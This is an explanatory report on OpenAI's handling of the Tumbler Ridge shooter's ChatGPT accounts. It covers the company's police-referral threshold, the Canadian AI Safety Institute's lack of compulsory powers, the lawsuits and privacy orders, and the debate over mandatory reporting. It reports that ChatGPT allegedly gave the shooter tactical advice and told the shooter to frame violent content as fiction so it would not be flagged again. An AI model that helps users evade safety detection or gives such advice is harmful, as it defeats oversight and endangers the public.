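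OpenAI's system appears to be much more selective than any version in the table. Even with 500 million users, the strict rule in the example would result in more than 5,000 reports to police, compared with the roughly 200 that OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026. Its detector may flag a far smaller share of users, its reviewers may reject far more cases, or planned violence may show up in chats less often than in the example. The company could probably refer several times as many people without overwhelming police forces worldwide.

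### Was it "fundamentally a human error"?

Two ministers discussed the failure at an event in Ottawa on April 30, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026). Miller, the culture minister, said people tended to think of it as a mistake by AI alone, but "at the end of the day it was fundamentally a human error". Solomon also noted that the software had flagged the shooter and that people had then decided not to report the shooter to police. But he complained that the government did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold".

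Miller was right about the step he had in mind, but the evidence points more towards a bad rule than towards "human error" in applying a sound one. If OpenAI is correct that its newer criteria would lead to a referral on the same facts, then changing the rule was enough to change the decision. The debate among about a dozen employees also suggests a bad rule, because either it was unclear or some of them could not accept its result.

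One reason to be wary of this explanation is that it suits OpenAI. The company has already replaced the rule, whereas an admission that its staff or managers had misjudged the evidence would be more useful to anyone suing it. Poor judgment may well have played some part. When almost every alarming conversation turns out to be harmless, as in the example, a reviewer who dismisses all of them will be right more than 99.9% of the time, and could easily come to expect the next one to be harmless too. But a dozen people argued over this case, so reviewers had not dismissed it as a matter of routine.

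The plaintiffs offer a third explanation, that the reviewers were right but their superiors had other concerns. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the seven families allege that OpenAI refused to report the user because doing so would "set a precedent" for calling the police whenever its security team found someone planning real violence. They argue the company wanted to hide how often that happened.

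This claim has a less sinister reading. A company that reports one user should, in fairness, report others like them, so a decision about one account can amount to a decision about the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold raises the number of false reports from 100 to 500, and a manager could have honest doubts about that. Still, if the allegation is true, someone chose to keep a high threshold after the company's own investigators had told them it was about to fail, and retraining reviewers would not prevent that kind of decision.

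On the public evidence, OpenAI's rule for calling the police was probably the main fault, and the reviewers' judgment a lesser one. Miller's phrase is true in a sense, because people wrote the rule, but it draws attention to the reviewers rather than to the people who set the threshold, who matter more. It also leaves out the missed second account and the tactical advice that Follman says ChatGPT gave the shooter, neither of which was a reviewer's mistake.

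Solomon's complaint was closer to the problem, though slightly overstated. He had received O'Leary's description of the newer criteria in February, and OpenAI had published its outline of the process two days before he spoke. But he still lacked the details that determine how cases are decided: the structured criteria, how strictly staff apply them, and how often they turn out to be wrong.

### What a competent review would need

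Someone checking this system from outside would need evidence that OpenAI has not published:

- The written referral criteria as they stood in June 2025, and every version since, with the guidance and examples that staff use to interpret them. The old text would show whether the reviewers followed their instructions. The new text would show how much has really changed.
- The settings at which the automated systems flag a conversation, and how many more cases staff would have to read if OpenAI lowered them.
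- Flagged cases from every outcome, including dismissals, which the outside reviewer should choose at random. The dismissed cases matter most, because that is where the next person like Van Rootselaar would be. Examples that the company chose would mostly show the system working.
- Error rates for the software and the staff separately, since a single figure for the whole system would not show which of them to fix.
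- The number of reviewers, their training, how many cases each one handles in a day, and how often a mental health or behavioural expert sees a case before the decision.
- A record of who made each referral decision, and how often a manager overruled the investigators in either direction. For June 2025 this would settle the main factual dispute in the lawsuits.
- The number of banned users who appeal and who win, and the number OpenAI catches coming back.

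A reviewer could learn something about mistaken bans from appeals, but much less about mistaken referrals to the police. OpenAI says people can appeal its enforcement decisions, but it describes no way to challenge a referral, and a user may not know about one until the police arrive.

OpenAI itself may not have reliable estimates of its error rates. It learns that it missed a dangerous user only if that person attacks someone and the connection comes out, as it did here. A reviewer could estimate the misses by planting realistic test conversations in the system and counting how many reach the right people, or by asking a second team to judge old cases without knowing what the first team decided. If the two teams often disagreed, the criteria would be too vague.

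False referrals are also difficult to count. The company would need to hear back from the police, and even then it may not be able to tell whether a referral was false. If officers visit someone who never hurts anybody, the report may have been wrong, or the visit may have prevented violence.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, should supply some of this information. Rijo notes that the company has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect and investigate violence, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. OpenAI will also choose which examples to include. Until the report comes out, an outside reviewer would have to get the dismissed cases or the June 2025 criteria directly from the company.

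## What is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and can it compel a company to open its files?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a research office in the federal industry department. It pays for academic work on the risks of AI, runs projects with government scientists and tests models with similar bodies abroad. No statute lets it demand a company's documents, so it could see OpenAI's referral criteria or dismissed cases only if the company agreed.

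### Origins, structure and money

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the institute in Montreal on November 12, 2024, with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a dedicated office in the department oversees the research agenda and deals with international partners. Most of the research happens elsewhere, in two streams:

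- CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds projects that outside experts propose and lead.
- The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, on priorities such as cybersecurity.

CIFAR's share of the original budget was $27 million, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. That left $23 million, or about $4.6 million a year, for the National Research Council's projects, the office and everything else. A minister can't reasonably send a professor with a CIFAR grant to inspect a company, so a request like Solomon's presumably fell to the part of the institute with less money.

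A senior official told The Logic that the institute would test companies' models, but that at the launch Ottawa was still working out which risks to look for and whether to assess systems before their release. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* raised doubts about whether the institute would go beyond technical research into policy and governance, which is largely what reviewing a company's rules for calling the police involves.

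### What it had worked on before 2026

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help Solomon answer questions in Parliament, gives the fullest account of the institute's early work. CIFAR announced ten research grants in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and making models trustworthy. Two longer projects followed in November, one on AI-generated material getting into the Canadian justice system and the other on AI models that handle some dialects worse than others. The National Research Council started 13 projects, including work on detecting deepfakes, safe robots and the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

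Much of the institute's other work was international. It co-led research with Australia on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI) for a network of national safety institutes. It also contributed the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu work to an exercise led by Singapore and the UK that tested models in several languages. In July 2025 it signed a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute to fund research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

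The department also mentions a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, as an example of the institute's partnerships with industry on "AI safety research and testing". However, the department's *Question Period Note* (2026), from the following June, describes a memorandum with Cohere that the Government of Canada signed on August 19, 2025 to explore where AI tools could improve public services. There may be two memoranda. If there is only one, the institute's main example of working with an AI developer on safety was mostly about the government using the developer's products.

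### How far this prepared it to review OpenAI

Some of this experience would help in reviewing OpenAI's protocols. A deepfake detector is a classifier, like some of the software that flags ChatGPT conversations. Scientists who have worked on deepfake detectors would know which error rates to ask OpenAI for, and would probably notice if the company supplied only the favorable ones.

But none of the work the department describes involved threat assessment (judging whether a person who talks about violence is likely to commit it), going through a company's case files, or questioning its staff about a decision. The institute could bring in people with those skills, such as RCMP officers or forensic psychologists, but that would not give it the right to see the files.

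The table compares the main tasks in a review of OpenAI with the institute's earlier work.

| Task | Does it need OpenAI's cooperation? | Had the institute done similar work? |
|---|---|---|
| Test how ChatGPT responds to talk of violence | No, since anyone can open an account | Yes, in testing models |
| Measure what the flagging software misses and wrongly flags | Yes | Partly, in deepfake detection and benchmarks |
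| Compare the referral criteria of June 2025 with later versions | Yes | No |
| Judge a random sample of dismissed cases again | Yes, and it would mean reading users' conversations | No |
| Find out who made a referral decision | Yes | No |

The first task deserves more attention. Follman reported that ChatGPT sometimes gave the shooter tactical advice, and the institute could check, without asking OpenAI for anything, whether the chatbot still does this. It could test O'Leary's promise of local help in the same way.

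Bélisle-Pipon (2026), who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University, argues in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that Ottawa's talks with the company neglected this side of the problem. Bélisle-Pipon thinks the commitments mainly extend OpenAI's monitoring of its users, when regulators should be asking how the model responds to someone whose talk of violence is escalating. If that is right, the institute was better suited to studying the model's responses than to answering Ottawa's question about monitoring.

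Still, outside tests can't show why nobody called the police in June 2025. A researcher posing as a dangerous user could see whether OpenAI banned the account, but not whether a reviewer had considered a referral or why they decided against it. OpenAI might also report the researcher to the police if it didn't know about the test.

### What the law lets it do

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes the institute's work on the web page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* as research, joint testing with other countries, and guidance for developers, users and the public. The description includes no power to inspect a company, give it orders or fine it. The department's 2026 briefing note lists several laws that already apply to AI, including the federal private-sector privacy act and the Criminal Code, but other authorities, such as the privacy commissioner,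 the police and the courts, enforce them.

The government originally planned for a stronger law to accompany the institute. When Champagne launched the institute, Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have allowed a minister to order companies to hand over certain records and, in some cases, to arrange audits. The bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, less than two months after the institute opened. That left the government without powers that might have backed up the institute's requests.

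The institute can ask OpenAI for documents, but OpenAI can refuse. The institute doesn't need a statute to publish its own findings, and it had already published joint test results with its foreign partners in February 2025. However, a company that shares files voluntarily can insist on confidentiality first, and can stop sharing if it dislikes where the review is going. The institute can recommend that OpenAI change its threshold, but can't require it to.

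Legal powers don't guarantee quick access, as OpenAI's challenge to the order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner shows, but they force a company to defend its refusal. OpenAI can turn down the institute without giving a reason.

Political pressure partly makes up for this. OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had publicly refused a government safety body's request after eight deaths, while ministers were openly discussing legislation. A slow or partial answer carries much less risk, because the public can't tell what the institute asked for. On April 30, Solomon said the institute was still working with OpenAI to get access to its protocols, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

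A written agreement could have reduced the problem by naming the documents, setting a deadline and specifying what the institute could publish. Neither the institute nor OpenAI has published one. A private agreement may exist, but the public can't hold either side to terms it hasn't seen. The institute does publish some of its other arrangements. Its page links to a memorandum with Australia, under which the two countries exchange information on AI risks and evaluations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

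### How the UK and US bodies get access

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work and also rely on companies' consent. In November 2024, The Logic reported that both countries' institutes were testing models that developers submitted voluntarily, and that the UK had had trouble getting access. In August 2024, the US body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced a formal agreement with OpenAI that gave it access to the company's major new models before and after their release.

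That access is to models, though, not to the files of the people who review users' conversations. Testers give a model questions and tasks to find out what it can do, such as whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. They don't need to know which users the company has banned or reported to the police. Ottawa was asking for something the usual arrangements with safety institutes don't cover.

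OpenAI also has less reason to agree to a review of its June 2025 decision than to a model test. A model test gives the company free expert work and may uncover a flaw before release, while a review might uncover evidence that the families suing it could use. OpenAI's cooperation with the British and American governments is therefore a poor guide to what it would show the Canadian government.

Canada relies on Britain even for model testing. The two governments renewed their partnership on October 13, 2026, when Solomon visited London. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes it as combining Canada's strengths in research with "the UK’s expertise in AI testing and evaluation". The governments agreed to share more information on the most advanced models and to explore staff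 exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their May 2024 deal already included staff exchanges and Canadian access to British computing power, The Logic reported at the time. It is not encouraging that they were still exploring exchanges more than two years later.

### What changed in 2026

By December 2026 the government had doubled its announced funding for the institute to $100 million, but had announced no new legal powers for it. The government's published descriptions of the institute don't include a staff count, so it is hard to say how many people could work on a review like the one of OpenAI.

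The new money came with *AI for All*, the national AI strategy that the government launched on June 4. It set aside $50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, do more technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The department's June briefing note calls the money "additional" but refers to "transparency evaluations", which could mean testing how open a model's developer is. The strategy's wording is more likely what the government meant. It also fits the institute's first blog post, published on July 8, about the information evaluators should share so that people can understand and trust their results. The institute could reasonably apply the same advice to its work on OpenAI.

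The strategy also commits Canada to work with the leading AI companies against cyber and national security threats. This again relies on cooperation, and the safety measures listed with it include no power to compel a company to take part. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that creating the institute was among the "baby steps in the right direction", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

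In September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, which set off a wider argument about whether AI could threaten humanity. At a Montreal conference on September 16, Solomon was asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He said "We take all the risks seriously" and pointed to the institute and its new $50 million (The Canadian Press, *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?*, 2026).

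The same day, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in work on safer AI by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero. Canada's contribution is $150 million, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). That is three times what the strategy gave the institute, which may be justified because a safer kind of AI could be worth far more than another testing office. But the investment won't help Ottawa find out how an existing company treats its users.

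Solomon also wanted an international body to do some of the testing. On September 22 he said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

On November 9, the Canadian government announced that it had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models and to disclose the models' capabilities, limitations and risks, but that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. In Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other companies had also committed to assess their most advanced models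 for potential harms. Both sets of commitments concern the models, so OpenAI could keep them all without showing the institute its rules for calling the police.

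## What did the institute get to see, and what became of its report?

On April 10, 2026, Solomon said the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. Less than three weeks later, he said the two sides were still settling what the institute would receive. No report seems to have come out since, and it is unclear whether the institute finished one.

### Solomon's three accounts of access

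Solomon spoke about the review three times that month, first at his party's convention in Montreal, then in the Senate, and finally at an event in Ottawa about young people and technology.

| Date | What the institute could see | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, party convention | It had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" | A report, which it was already working on |
| April 14, Senate | It was "engaged with OpenAI to look closely at their systems" | An assessment for Solomon, to help the government decide what type of regulation to use |
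| April 30, Ottawa event | It was working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI" | Not described, though Solomon said the government had to "first see what's in there" |

Anja Karadeglija of The Canadian Press wrote both the April 10 and April 30 stories, so the discrepancy probably doesn't come from two reporters hearing different things. In the later story, carried by Lethbridge News Now, she pointed out that Solomon had changed his account. But in the earlier one, as Narcity ran it, the only quoted word about access is "protocols". The claim that the institute had gained access to all of them is Karadeglija's paraphrase, so Solomon's exact words may have been a little weaker.

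The statements may be consistent if OpenAI had agreed by April 10 to open its files and Solomon described that agreement as access. The institute could then have been "engaged" with the company on April 14 and still have been working out on April 30 which documents it would get. But Solomon also said the institute's report was under way, and it couldn't have written much about documents it had not received. Perhaps its staff had only started planning the report.

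The institute may instead have had some documents by April 10, such as written policies, and spent the following weeks negotiating for more sensitive ones. Solomon's later remarks partly support this. He indicated on April 30 that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. When a reporter asked how far they had got, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". If the institute did have some documents by April 10, the only mistake that day was the word "all". It was a serious mistake, because a written policy alone would not show how dangerous a user must look before staff call the police.

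OpenAI may also have given broad access and then narrowed it, though nothing public suggests that it did. The mother of a wounded 12-year-old girl sued the company in the B.C. Supreme Court in March (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*), and seven families sued in April, so its lawyers would naturally want to check anything that a government body might later quote. But Solomon had openly criticised OpenAI in February and had little reason to hide it if the company had narrowed access.

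Under each of these explanations, the April 10 claim, read plainly to mean that the institute could read all of OpenAI's protocols, was either untrue or did not stay true. Solomon's Senate testimony four days later also casts doubt on it. According to the Senate of Canada transcript, he brought up the OpenAI review in three answers and never said that the institute had the documents. In one answer he said that the company had to "open up the door" to the institute, which sounds as if it had not yet done so. This wording is weak evidence, since he was listing his earlier demands from memory and mixing his tenses.

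Solomon probably overstated the institute's access on April 10. For almost three weeks afterward, the public had reason to believe that a federal body could already examine all the rules OpenAI used to decide whether to call the police, when the two sides had not yet agreed on what it would see. The slow progress itself was not scandalous, since it can easily take eight weeks, the time between Solomon's March call with Altman and the April 30 event, to agree on terms for sharing confidential information.

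### What the institute was reviewing

Accounts of the review also differ on what the institute was supposed to examine. CKOM, a Saskatoon radio station, reported that, according to Solomon's statement after the March call, the institute would examine "the company's model". BetaKit reported from the same statement that the institute would examine a report OpenAI was going to write about its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators. By April 10, Solomon was referring to protocols. In the Senate, he said "safety protocols" in two answers and "systems" in another.

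Some of this may be loose wording. "Model" usually means the AI behind ChatGPT, but a minister's office could also use it to mean a company's way of doing things. Still, the institute could draw quite different conclusions from reviewing the AI than from reviewing the company's practices.

If the institute tested the AI model, it could say how ChatGPT responds to someone who seems to be planning violence. Follman's reporting gives a good reason to check. As Vennavally-Rao relays it, the shooter used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier content and advised presenting violent material as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". Whether ChatGPT still gives this kind of advice also matters for the protocols, because detection software is less useful if the chatbot helps people avoid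 it. But even if ChatGPT did well in every such test, OpenAI could still decide not to report a dangerous user.

A review of the protocols would address that decision more directly, provided it included the rules from June 2025. The systems Solomon described in March were new. If the institute received only the new rules, it could judge whether OpenAI's 2026 policy was sensible but not explain what went wrong in 2025.

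Judging those rules would take expertise in assessing threats of violence, which the institute's earlier projects had not involved. Senator Muggli told Solomon in April that thousands of educators, mental health professionals and police officers in Canada had trained to assess such threats among young people. She credited Kevin Cameron, who developed a model for this work after a 1999 school shooting in Taber, Alberta. It isn't known whether the institute asked any of them for help.

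A review of OpenAI's own report would show the least. The institute could judge whether the company's description made sense and whether important figures, such as error rates, were missing, but not whether the description was accurate. The report was also rather narrow. It covered systems for catching repeat violators, which concern the missed second account more than the decision not to call the police about the first. Even if a favourable review were fair to what OpenAI had written, the public might mistake it for approval of the whole process.

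Solomon's remark about algorithms suggests that by the end of April the talks had gone beyond written policies. He may have meant the software that flags conversations for human review, which the institute was probably best able to judge. It is also the part OpenAI has the most reason to guard, because if what the software looks for leaked, users could word their messages to avoid being flagged. The institute could reduce that risk by examining the software on OpenAI's premises, or by sending test conversations and receiving only the results.

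The purpose of the review was no clearer. In March the institute was going to give technical advice to Solomon's office. On April 10 he promised that "we will get accountability", and on April 14 he said that the review's findings would help the government choose a type of regulation. Accountability requires finding out who decided what in June 2025, and why. Someone drafting a regulation would mostly want to know how OpenAI's system works now, how often it goes wrong and what it would cost to change. Solomon may have wanted both, but OpenAI had much more reason to resist questions about June 2025, because the answers could help the people suing it.

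### What happened from May to December

Searches of news coverage and public web pages up to December 5, 2026 turned up no official update on the review's progress after Solomon's statement of April 30. They found no announcement that the report was finished, no published version or summary, and no statement that OpenAI had refused access. The searches did not cover House of Commons debates, committee evidence or access-to-information releases, so an MP may have asked about the report and received an answer there.

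On June 10, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would place duties on chatbot services. Solomon had told senators that he would respond once he had the institute's assessment, but the bill came only six weeks after he said that the institute was still settling what it would see. It's hard to believe that a full assessment shaped the bill, because in that time the institute would have had to agree on terms, get the documents, study them and report. It could have given some quick advice, which might have been useful because at the end of April the government had not yet decided whether its online harms bill would cover chatbots.

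By late September, the review should have been running for more than five months. When Mother Jones published its account of the shooter's conversations, the federal government said the account raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and Solomon's office said he had not known about those specific conversations. So either the institute had not seen them or it had not told the minister what was in them.

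The explanation may be fairly innocent. In February, ministers avoided discussing details of the shooting with OpenAI because of the police investigation, and the institute may have done the same. If so, even a finished report would have left out the case that prompted it. It could have described OpenAI's rules in general, but not how staff had applied them to this user.

On November 10, a reporter in Vancouver asked Solomon whether Canada had enough safeguards on AI. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) quotes him pointing to the institute's new funding and saying its work covers model testing, model evaluations, model release and incident reporting. He also said a planned digital regulator would "have teeth to hold big tech accountable". The quoted remarks do not mention the OpenAI review, but the question was about advanced AI in general, so one answer should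 not be given much weight. Still, seven months earlier Solomon had presented the institute's report as a way to hold OpenAI accountable, and now he was giving that job to a regulator that Canada was still setting up.

OpenAI has said little about the review. In March, its spokesperson told BetaKit that the company remained "committed to continuing this work with the Canadian government", but did not name the institute. There is no public record of OpenAI confirming which documents it provided or disputing either of Solomon's accounts of the institute's access.

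The institute may have finished a report that the government has decided to keep private. Solomon never clearly promised to publish one. He told senators that the institute would "report back to me", and his office had described the institute's role as giving him expert advice. An access-to-information request might produce only a copy with the most important pages blacked out, because federal law lets the government withhold advice prepared for ministers and protects companies' trade secrets and confidential business information.

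Still, the review more likely stalled or became much smaller than Solomon had described. The government had promised accountability, so it had good reason to announce that the work was complete. Without revealing OpenAI's secrets, it could have said in a short statement whether the review had ended, what kinds of document the institute had read and whether OpenAI had refused any requests. If the government has made such a statement, it has attracted very little notice.

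### Other ways to get the records

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for some of the same information. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the commissioner's office first requested details of the company's policies and practices and of the shooter's interactions with its applications. The office says OpenAI did not comply. It opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to provide the information. The latest reported step came on October 30, when the office said OpenAI had asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order.

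This makes Solomon's April 10 claim harder to accept. In February, OpenAI had told him it was committed to "an ongoing partnership with federal and provincial governments". Yet it did not provide details of its policies that a provincial regulator had asked for. OpenAI may have seen the two requests differently, since a regulator can find that a company broke the law, while the institute can only advise. It may also object to only part of the order, since The Canadian Press describes the dispute as being over "certain documents". But given its caution with the regulator, OpenAI probably did not give the institute all of its protocols within five weeks of Solomon's call with Altman.

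Even if the commissioner wins, the investigation may not explain why OpenAI didn't call the police. It concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether that use is appropriate, including whether the answers influence people's behaviour. The investigation could produce important findings about the chatbot's conversations with the shooter, but the decision not to call the police is a separate matter. The commissioner could also publish conclusions without releasing the documents behind them.

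The RCMP may already have more evidence than any other public body, since it says that every company it approached has complied with its requests. Its investigation was still under way in early December. Police evidence often becomes public at a trial, but the shooter is dead, so there will be no trial unless prosecutors charge somebody else. Some of the evidence is more likely to come out at the inquest that the province's chief coroner ordered in March. The inquest's remit includes the role of AI, and it can hear witnesses in public. The jury can recommend changes but can't find anyone legally responsible, and a British Columbia coroner may have trouble forcing employees in California to testify.

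The lawsuits in California offer the best chance of seeing OpenAI's internal records. Bond reports that the families accuse the company of failing to warn police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. If the cases go forward, the plaintiffs can demand relevant documents and question employees under oath. They could ask for the June 2025 criteria, the investigators' recommendation and the messages in which staff or managers decided what to do. If OpenAI refuses, a court can order it to produce them, but the institute has no such power.

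OpenAI has filed a motion to move the cases to Canada. It argues that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to give evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The argument is reasonable for questions about what caused the attack, since OpenAI will presumably want to show what others knew and failed to do. It is weaker for questions about the referral decision, because the people who made that decision and their records are probably in the United States. A Canadian court could also order OpenAI to produce documents, but restarting the cases there would take time.

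OpenAI also says in the motion that the lawsuits would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". This is a little awkward for the company, which later challenged the privacy commissioner's order in a Canadian court, although the phrase MLex quotes refers to Canada's scrutiny of its own institutions rather than of OpenAI.

The cases remain before Judge Corley in California. In her December 3 ruling on the chat logs, she gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrower way to seal the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press. The released logs should let the public check Follman's reporting, including his claim that the final exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about when shootings happen during school hours. If that is right, the second ChatGPT account contained a much clearer sign of an imminent attack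 than anything reported from the first. OpenAI would then have to explain whether its software flagged those messages. Even an immediate flag might have come too late, since staff would have had to read it and reach the right police officers within hours.

Corley's ruling also weakens one reason OpenAI might give for withholding users' conversations from a body like the institute. She found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applied to ChatGPT. She was deciding what to seal in a court file, so her ruling doesn't settle what OpenAI may give a foreign government. But if the company made the same argument to Ottawa, the institute would now have a good answer.

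OpenAI's internal discussions of the June decision may become public as exhibits or testimony if the cases get that far. The plaintiffs could also settle first, which might leave the company's internal records as private as they were in April.

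## Was it right to wait before regulating?

On April 30, 2026, Solomon told an audience in Ottawa that the government had to see what OpenAI provided before it could regulate. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said, according to Lethbridge News Now, and he urged caution about responding too quickly. He had good reason to be careful about a law requiring OpenAI to report more users to the police. But Ottawa didn't need to see the company's internal information before proposing a law that would require OpenAI to disclose it.

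Solomon's argument depends on four claims:

- A rule drawn from one extreme case will fit ordinary cases badly.
- The government did not yet know how OpenAI's referral threshold worked.
- The institute's review would tell it soon enough.
- Waiting would do less harm than a bad rule.

### What the maxim originally meant

The saying that hard cases make bad law dates back to at least 1837 and began as a warning to judges. In *Winterbottom v. Wright*, heard by the English Court of Exchequer in 1842, a mail-coach driver said that a coach with hidden defects had broken down and lamed him for life. He sued the man who had promised the Postmaster-General to keep the coach safe. The judges held that he could not sue because he had no contract with that man, having been hired by a different contractor. Lord Abinger, the senior judge, feared "an infinity of actions" if they allowed the claim. Baron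 Rolfe admitted that the result was a hardship for the driver but said it should not influence the court, since "hard cases, it has been frequently observed, are apt to introduce bad law."

Rolfe was worried about sympathy for one injured person. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. used the maxim to warn about the pressure of a famous case in his dissent in *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904), a U.S. Supreme Court antitrust case about a company that had combined two competing railways. "Great cases like hard cases make bad law", he wrote, because "some accident of immediate overwhelming interest" stirs people's feelings and distorts their judgment.

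Rolfe's warning hardly applies to a legislature. A judge has to decide the dispute at hand, and the ruling then affects people in different situations. Parliament would have been writing a law for future conversations, not deciding the Tumbler Ridge case. It could consult experts, look at many other cases, add exceptions and amend the law if it worked badly. If judges should not stretch a rule to help an injured man, legislators have a reason to consider changing the rule.

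The later history of the coach driver's case doesn't support Solomon's argument either. American courts rejected the rule in 1916 and British courts in 1932, so the judges' caution had protected for decades a rule that later judges thought was wrong. In 1923 the American legal scholar Arthur Corbin reversed the maxim, arguing that it was at least as true that hard cases make good law, since they expose rules that offend people's settled convictions.

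Holmes's version suits Solomon's purpose better because ministers face more public pressure than judges do. After a school shooting, they could easily have passed a harsh, badly designed law.

### Would a law based on Tumbler Ridge fit other cases?

A law that sets a referral threshold faces this danger. Everyone looking back at the June 2025 conversations knows what the user did later, so almost any threshold that would have missed her looks too high. People who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone don't make the news. A legislator who thinks only about this case sees the benefit of a lower threshold but not the false positives it would produce.

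Canada had a version of this argument in 2021, when the government proposed rules that would have made online platforms look for harmful content and report some of it quickly to the police. Critics warned that companies would report too much. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026) that the government's later bill exempted private messages and did not require platforms to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material. He thinks forcing chatbot companies to report users would revive the plan that ministers dropped.

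In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Danielle Giansante (2026) argues for a legal duty to report. Giansante contends that voluntary promises are no substitute for enforceable rules, because companies that set their own thresholds and face no consequences for mistakes will tend to do nothing. Giansante points out that banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and that health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. The essay appeared on the website of CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the clinic's position.

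The comparison with banks is useful, but it supports a less strict law than one requiring companies to call the police. Canadian banks send their reports to a federal financial intelligence agency, which decides what to pass on. A bank can therefore report a suspicion without sending officers to a customer's door. The comparison with health professionals is weaker, because a psychologist has usually met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only what the user typed.

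In the newspaper column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist objects that a low standard for mandatory reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. One reply is that OpenAI's staff had already read the shooter's conversations, and a law could require companies to report the dangers they find without requiring them to look for any. But a company could then avoid the duty by looking less. To prevent that, the law would have to require some monitoring, and Geist's objection would apply again. Supporters of mandatory reporting need an answer to this, which Giansante's essay doesn't give.

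The other main objection is that reporting to police could discourage people from seeking help. In the essay carried by the British Columbia news site The Tyee, Bélisle-Pipon argues that people tell chatbots about their distress because the exchange feels private and free of judgment, and that the most vulnerable may stop confiding if they think a company may send their words to the police. He acknowledges that nobody has studied this effect. The same risk exists now, because OpenAI already scans conversations and refers some users to police under criteria they can't read. A clear legal threshold might reassure people who have dark thoughts but no plan to hurt anyone, though a low or vague one would probably frighten them more.

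Bélisle-Pipon wants Parliament to define when companies must make referrals, with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and the police. An independent body would assess the flagged conversations, using professionals who can tell violent thoughts from an intention to act. This would solve much of the problem of false positives, since a specialist would usually close the file on a mistaken report. But more strangers would read private conversations, and someone would have to pay for enough specialists.

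Solomon was right to wait on this kind of law. All these versions of it still need a threshold, and Parliament could not sensibly choose one without knowing how many people would meet it and how often reviewers get such cases wrong. In April, nobody outside OpenAI had those figures.

There was more evidence for other kinds of law, because Tumbler Ridge was not the only case. Australia, California and New York had all introduced enforceable rules for chatbots between August and November 2025, before the shooting. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, also cite the use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. These cases offer little evidence on when to call the police, but they do support duties to test products and protect children. A legislator could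 have justified those duties without mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

### Did Ottawa know too little to act?

Solomon was telling the truth about what the government didn't know. He had asked OpenAI in February how its reviewers applied the threshold, and two months later he was still calling it a "black box".

But this is a weak reason to put off every law, because the company had the facts and Ottawa had no general power to make it share them with policymakers. The government could wait a very long time if it has to see the information before it regulates but needs regulation to be sure of seeing it.

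The police, the courts and privacy regulators all have legal ways to compel OpenAI to hand over records. But none of them had the job of telling ministers how OpenAI's threshold worked so that Parliament could judge it.

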